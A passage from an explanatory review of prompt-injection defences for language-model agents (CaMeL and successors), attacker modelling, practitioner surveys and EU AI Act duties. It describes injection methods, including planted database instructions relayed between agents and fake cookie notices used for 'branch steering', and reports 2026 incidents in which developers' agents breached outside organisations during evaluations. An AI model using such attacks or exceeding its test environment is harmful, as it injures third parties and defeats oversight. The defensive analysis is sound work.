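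Garby and colleagues also found that secrets could leak past the policy checks. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. For a wealthy customer, the variable stays unmarked, so a later step can email it to an attacker. AgentDojo's attacks didn't reveal this flaw, which Garby and colleagues found by studying the interpreter.

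### Successors to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on an interpreter that they proved tracks data correctly. Before acting, the agent tests its program on artificial data, so it can correct mistakes without reading anything an attacker has written. The program can also mark specific pieces of untrusted data as trustworthy. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its checks switched on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill using details from a text file, whose contents the attacker had replaced. Preventing the program from marking the file as trustworthy would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill that way.

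More capable models seem to lose less from such restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL, without security policies, to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

On their separate security benchmark, however, attacks succeeded only 1.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect which attacks the benchmark includes, because adaptive attacks in large-scale tests have had some success against every leading model tested. The case for CaMeL therefore depends largely on attacks outside the benchmark, since the benchmark results alone would hardly justify its drawbacks.

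Countermeasures reduce task completion much more when an agent can't plan its work in advance. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks. On the same benchmark, *Kairos* (2026), which enforces its rules at the boundary of the system, reduced the attack success rate from 37.8 per cent to 1.7 per cent. When there was no attack, it completed 51.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed 37.1 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for the undefended agent.

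The Kairos results also show why a defence needs to be tested against new attacks designed to defeat it. Kairos cut the success rate of AgentDojo's existing attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. On *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, attacks optimised against Kairos succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent against an agent without a defence. The benchmarks differ, so not all of the increase comes from the adaptation, but a company that relied on the lower figure could underestimate its exposure by a factor of three.

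### Where the attacker goes next

The staged method's fourth premise is that a countermeasure that improves the measured result also reduces the harm. This premise can fail even if the countermeasure withstands adaptive attacks on the part it protects, because the attacker may attack another part of the system.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a Slack message to a colleague summarising the job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outside address.

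Each agent had followed its own program, but untrusted text had become a trusted instruction as it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data. Across the five models, attacks on the security benchmark succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels.

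*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear there. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

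An attacker can't add steps to such a plan, but she can influence which steps the agent follows. Most plans include a branch for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent took that branch, clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. They call this attack "branch steering". A test that counted only actions outside the plan would have missed the attack.

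The effect on harm depends on how many attackers switch to another method. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on an email assistant and 30 per cent succeed, causing 300 thefts. A countermeasure lowers the success rate to 5 per cent, so the designer expects 50 thefts. If 600 of the attempts move to fraudulent phone calls, which succeed 20 per cent of the time, the total is 400 × 0.05 + 600 × 0.2 = 140 thefts. The countermeasure still prevents 160 thefts a year, but the designer expected it to prevent 250. If the phone calls succeeded more than about 47 per cent of the time, the countermeasure would increase the number of thefts.

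### Repairing the model or the system around it

The designer can often choose between making the model harder to fool and making its mistakes less harmful. For the email assistant, she could train the model to ignore instructions in incoming mail, or require the user to approve every new recipient. Training lets the assistant work alone, but the training's success depends on how well the model recognises new attacks. Approval works whatever the hostile email says, as long as the user reads the request before agreeing to it.

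*AgentDyn* shows that a model built to resist prompt injection can perform worse on new tasks. Under attack, one such model, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4 per cent on AgentDyn. The attack success rate rose more than fourfold, from 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo.

A restriction outside the model is also easier to test, because the designer doesn't need to find an email that fools the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that treats the model as already compromised. The researchers inserted the malicious action directly into the agent's work and checked whether the surrounding system blocked it. The designer of the email assistant could order it to send the planted account number to a stranger and check whether the message goes out. If the system blocks the message, it will also block the same message when an attack email causes it, however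 well written that email is. The test doesn't cover harm the assistant can do with permitted actions, such as giving Anna the wrong date.

When the harm comes from the model's answer itself, restricting the surrounding system may do little to prevent it. If a doctor relies on a model to read an X-ray, an altered image can mislead her without triggering any forbidden action. The designer then has to improve the model or have someone check its answers. Where system restrictions do help, the designer can combine them with a better model, so that the model resists most attacks and the restrictions limit the damage from the rest.

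### When to accept the risk

Accepting a risk can be reasonable if every effective countermeasure costs more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose an email assistant handles 10,000 tasks a month, each worth 50 cents to the company, and a design like CaMeL would stop it from completing 13 per cent of them. The company would lose 1,300 × 0.50 = 650 dollars a month. If attackers try twice a month, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cause 5,000 dollars of damage each time they succeed, the expected loss is 2 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 200 dollars a month, so the design would cost more than it saved even if it stopped every attack.

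If the company then lets the assistant pay invoices, and a successful attack costs 100,000 dollars, the expected loss rises to 4,000 dollars a month and the design is worth its cost. The design becomes worth buying once each successful attack costs more than 16,250 dollars. Before paying for the whole design, the company should also consider cheaper measures, such as limiting the size of payments.

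The designer should repeat the calculation with a higher success rate, because the simulation may have missed more effective attacks. If the true rate were 20 per cent instead of 2, the company would lose 2,000 dollars a month with the original assistant, and accepting the risk would be a mistake. She can be more comfortable with the decision if the company would notice an attack quickly, could reverse the damage and could afford the worst plausible loss.

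The decision also depends on who bears the loss. A company may reasonably risk 200 dollars a month of its own money, but it cannot use the same calculation to justify accepting, on other people's behalf, a risk to its customers' savings or to a cyclist at a junction. If it accepts a risk, it should record the figures and decide in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a new permission for the assistant or the publication of a stronger attack.

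## How far the modelled attacker matches real attacks and working practice

The staged method's fifth premise is that, after release, the system and its attackers will match the ones the designer modelled. Simulation can't test this premise, because every simulation starts from the designer's description of the attacker. The evidence has to come from people who run machine learning systems and from records of real attacks on those systems.

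### What practitioners say about their defences

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They write in their introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their models, and Microsoft repeated the figure in a blog post that October. In their detailed findings, however, three government organisations didn't answer the question satisfactorily, and 22 of the other 25 said they lacked the tools. The 25 in the introduction therefore seems to be the number of organisations that answered, though the proportion lacking tools is almost the same either way.

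Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threat and thought attacks on models looked futuristic. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. Most of the 28 worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, which one would expect to be better prepared than others.

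In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons by interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing platform. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards.

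Several participants regarded security and machine learning as separate fields. They learned what their projects, clients and courses required, which hardly ever included such attacks. Security teams and machine learning teams rarely talked to each other, and it was often unclear which team had to protect the model. The main exception was a defence contractor who encountered such attacks regularly and had to persuade data suppliers that the attacks were real.

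Mink and colleagues looked for obstacles to defences, but their sample can't show how common each one is. Interviews also can't show that leaving a model undefended is a mistake, since a company that loses money to phishing every month may be right to deal with that first. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations put in more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Setting priorities this way is sensible if the expectation is well founded, but a team that doesn't monitor its models has little to base that expectation on.

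More recent studies are small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Participants with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. The survey found no such link for a background in machine learning, but the result for work experience in machine learning narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056 against 0.05). With 12 participants, one or two different answers could have made that result significant.

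Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three threat-modelling methods at a small German company. Its system resembles the hypothetical email assistant in that language models read customers' emails and PDF attachments and help to write market reports. The researchers compared each method's output with OWASP's list of vulnerabilities in language-model applications. The methods found different threats, and all gave limited support for dealing with threats from suppliers and security problems involving people's behaviour. Seven members of the company's team then judged the methods from a written report, without having applied them. The trial shows which listed threats a method can overlook, but not which ones attackers use.

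### What outsiders can reach

An attacker model also makes claims about access, and practitioners are in a better position to check these. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with machine learning what third parties can reach in their systems. About half had models in production. The most common answers were:

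| What a third party can do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see the outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Submit inputs without seeing the outputs | 7.4% |
| (Incomplete answers) | 25.1% |

Grosse and colleagues found that only 4.1 per cent gave third parties the access needed for white-box evasion. The figure rose to 34.6 per cent without the requirement that the attacker can see inside the model. This supports the view of Rios Insua and colleagues that attackers rarely have perfect knowledge.

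Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that outsiders may send with the number that published attacks need:

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
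| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1 per cent didn't answer. The attacks in most of the evasion papers need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few companies set a limit in that range, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume unrealistic numbers of queries. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or where there is none, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Those cases together account for 24.1 per cent of respondents.

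Grosse and colleagues found a similar mismatch for poisoning. In 13 of 16 papers from an earlier survey, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three, more than that. Only 6.6 per cent of respondents said that their training data were publicly accessible, but many others took some of their data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with them. The researchers used the share of data from public sources to estimate how much an attacker could alter. By this estimate, an attack that needs 5 per cent of the data would be possible against 40.6 per cent of respondents.

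The share of training data that comes from public sources is a crude measure of an attacker's capability. If a developer takes half of her data from the web, no single attacker can write that whole half. But the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, which can be a tiny share of the total, so an attacker might succeed with a far smaller share than the percentages in the older papers.

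These figures also cover only the access that owners knowingly give to third parties, so they leave out employees and people who steal a model or build a good surrogate. The white-box test is therefore still a valid way to look for the worst case, though the low figure for white-box access weakens the argument for accepting large drawbacks to guard against that case.

Grosse and colleagues collected their survey responses in 2023 and didn't recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey contains little about agents. An attacker who emails the hypothetical assistant needs very little access. Like the attackers in the 7.4 per cent row, she can submit text but may never see what the model does with it. Grosse and colleagues point out that research has paid too little attention to attackers who get no feedback.

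### What attackers have been seen to do

At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) followed up this remark in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites.

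In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that take little effort and have been known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. On their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted.

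This is good evidence that simple methods work against a detector in commercial use, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the pages were selected from cases the detector was uncertain about. Biggio and Roli advise designers to simulate an attacker who makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. If a phisher did this successfully, the detector would classify her page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would not be among the uncertain cases. An analyst also can't usually tell from a finished page whether its author found the trick by guessing or by calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their poster that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they can't yet prove it.

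Facebook's spam detector combines machine learning with other methods across four layers. The early layers block attacks that need large numbers of attempts, and deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The response is also delayed, so a spammer may not know which of her actions caused it, or that a model was involved at all. In most simulations, the attacker queries a model and gets an immediate answer, which makes the task much easier.

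The other case is a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on knowledge of phishing and web pages. A real attacker who values time more than queries would prefer the third-placed team's attack.

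Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the time people spent. They recommend that attacker models include costs, since a real attacker will choose the cheapest method that works.

The staged method can cover such an attacker if her low-effort method lies within the feasible set, because she then does no more damage than the worst attack in that set. But most of the uncertain phishing pages were unlike the training data, so a simulation that only made small changes to known pages would probably not have produced them. A designer's system could do very well against small changes and still fail to stop a phisher who designs a new page from scratch.

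In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), one of 15 practitioners interviewed described common criminals who exploited gaps in an AI system to commit semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, still reports no confirmed case of a real intruder using gradients, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than an independent search of recent incidents.

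### Eighty-nine attack scenarios

People attack machine learning systems even without using gradients. Mink and colleagues list three real cases: attackers poisoned the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it flagged harmless files, fooled face recognition at the Chinese company Ant Group to impersonate customers, and taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected 89 attack scenarios that they call real-world. The sources they list add up to 88: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the research literature. They found that convolutional neural networks, which are mostly used on images, were among the most targeted models.

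Apruzzese and colleagues had found no adversarial examples in the same database that supplied 60 of these scenarios. The two results are compatible, because Tidjon and Khomh counted a much wider range of attacks. But scenarios from the literature show what researchers can do, and the early ATLAS entries have a similar limitation. Microsoft's blog post describes those entries as methods that Microsoft and MITRE had confirmed to be effective against production systems, which does not mean that any criminal had used them. The prominence of image networks may therefore reflect what researchers like to test.

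The maturity labels that ATLAS added in 2025 help with this problem, but the number of entries in a catalogue doesn't measure how often attacks happen. Ten reports of poisoning and one of evasion don't show that poisoning is ten times as common, because one entry can represent a single experiment or thousands of attacks.

### Attacks that leave no record

Records of attacks overrepresent those that somebody noticed. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines phishing messages that passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. These messages were available to study only because their recipients recognised and reported them. Any message that also deceived its recipient would be missing from the collection.

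This can distort a company's view of the attacks it faces. Suppose 100 crude attacks and 100 carefully optimised ones get past a filter in a year, and users notice 40 per cent of the crude attacks but only 2 per cent of the optimised ones. The company's records will contain 40 crude attacks and two optimised ones, so optimised attacks will make up less than 5 per cent of the record despite being half of the total.

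This argument explains why the records could be empty even if optimised attacks were common, but it is equally compatible with no such attacks having happened. If criminals used them widely, some trace should eventually turn up, such as a seized tool or a confession. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on forensic methods that could recognise an adversarial example after the event.

An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best version and repeats the process. A phisher who sends 20 versions of an email and reuses the most successful one does much the same. Evidence against attackers using gradients therefore doesn't undermine the staged method's assumption that they search for what works.

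The cost of an attack can also change. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of the AI group at the security company Sophos. He thinks criminals can do the optimisation cheaply, but that it is expensive to build a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature. If software can do this engineering, that expense falls.

Suppose such a tool costs 20,000 dollars to build and each successful attack brings in 50 dollars. The attacker needs 400 successes to recover her money, and may prefer to keep guessing. If a coding agent builds the tool for 500 dollars, she needs only ten. Evidence from 2022 that criminals avoided expensive methods would then be a poor guide to what they do now. A designer can include the tool's cost in the attacker model and calculate how low it must fall for the attack to become worthwhile, as in the earlier calculation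 of how many attempts would make one attack cost more than another.

### When the attacker is the developer's own agent

Every attacker described so far has been a person who wants something from the system. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models, in July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

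The most obvious failure was a wrong assumption about capability. The developers were testing what their agents could do in a limited environment, but the agents could reach beyond its intended limits. In the staged method's terms, the real feasible set was larger than the stated one.

The goal was also unusual. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident and concluded in August 2026 that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. A team listing likely attackers of Hugging Face would probably not have included a test run at another company. But an intruder has to get in whatever the motive, so a description of the technical goal, such as access to an internal server, could cover this attacker as well as ordinary thieves.

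The threat list of the company running the test has a more serious gap. Its designers would normally treat the agent as the thing to protect and measure harm to their own system and users. Here the agent was the attacker, and the victims were outside the diagram. To include such cases, a team has to add the outside organisations its agent could reach to the diagram and write an attacker model in which the agent is the attacker.

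For the hypothetical email assistant, this attacker would know everything in the mailbox and could use every tool the assistant has. The designer can order the assistant to take each forbidden action and check whether the surrounding system prevents it, as in the test from *Bounded Agents*, without having to guess the attacker's goal. The 2026 incidents show that a developer can be wrong about what separates a test from the outside world. They happened in evaluations of hacking ability, so they aren't evidence of how likely an ordinary office assistant is to attack anyone.

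### How an assessment goes out of date

Even if the designer described the attackers correctly, the system may change after she has tested it. The following changes to the email assistant would each affect a different part of her work:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the language model | Measured attack success rates | The search for attacks, on the new model |
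| The assistant gains a tool for paying invoices | The attacker's capability and the cost of a successful attack | The diagram, the attacker model and the risk calculation |
| The developers retrain on last month's mail | Results on poisoning and backdoors | Checks on the new data and tests of the new model |
| A supplier changes a library or a data source | The threat list | The review of trust boundaries |
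| Somebody publishes a tool that automates an attack | The estimated number of attempts | The risk calculation |

After an update, the designer can replay the old attack emails as an easy first check, but she also has to search for new ones, as she does after adding a countermeasure.

Suppose the provider updates the model every two months, and each update has a 10 per cent chance of opening a serious weakness. If the team tests once a year, there is about a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one of the six updates between tests opens such a weakness, and the team might not find out for months.

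Changes to a model can also hinder the attacker. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier assessments for ignoring that modern models change, and argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors whose models change. An attack prepared on a copy of last month's model may fail on this month's. This protection is unreliable if the attacker can repeat her search, or if the weak point is a permission that no update changes.

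Changes are harder to track when suppliers provide the tools or models. Of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews, 16 built their models with standard toolkits, ten used a machine learning service and only two built everything themselves. Many security analysts assumed that the toolkits were already secure against attacks on models. In the later survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1 per cent of respondents took models from third parties and fine-tuned them. An attacker could plant a backdoor in such a model without access to the respondents' data.

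The supplier's ordinary software can also expose a company to attack. Tidjon and Khomh examined 854 code repositories used in machine learning and found the most vulnerabilities in well-known projects, including TensorFlow and the image library OpenCV. Some of the most serious ones came from other packages that the projects depended on, so a company can become vulnerable without changing its own code.

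Contracts and certificates may not make up for being unable to examine a supplier's system. One participant in the industry interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that a company can test its own security but has to take its supplier's on trust, even after visiting the data centre, so it can't give its own clients a firm assurance. Another complaint was that current ISO standards don't address threats specific to AI. These are individual opinions, but they describe a real difficulty for the staged method, because a designer can't simulate attacks on parts of a system that she isn't allowed to examine.

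### What the law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act deal directly with attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

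Many systems in this field fall outside Article 15. The Act expressly excludes tools for detecting financial fraud from the high-risk category for credit scoring, and an ordinary spam filter or email assistant wouldn't normally be high-risk either.

Providers of high-risk systems also have more time than the original Act gave them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

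Article 15 doesn't explicitly require providers to simulate attacks. Other parts of the Act require testing against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and signed test reports in the technical documentation, so a threat list alone would not be enough. But a provider could run a few standard attacks with their default settings and record in the documentation that they failed. The articles don't require the adaptive attacks that have broken many published defences, although an authority might reasonably ask for them, and technical standards could make the duty more specific.

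Article 55 is more explicit, requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers that break them.

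Article 55 therefore requires simulated attacks, but these target the model and concern large-scale harm. It doesn't require anyone to check whether a particular company's email assistant will forward an account number to a stranger. It also doesn't specify what the simulated attacker knows, how many attempts she gets or when the tester may stop.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore produce a new model every month by retraining, without a new assessment, and would have to decide for itself whether to repeat the simulated attacks on each one before release.
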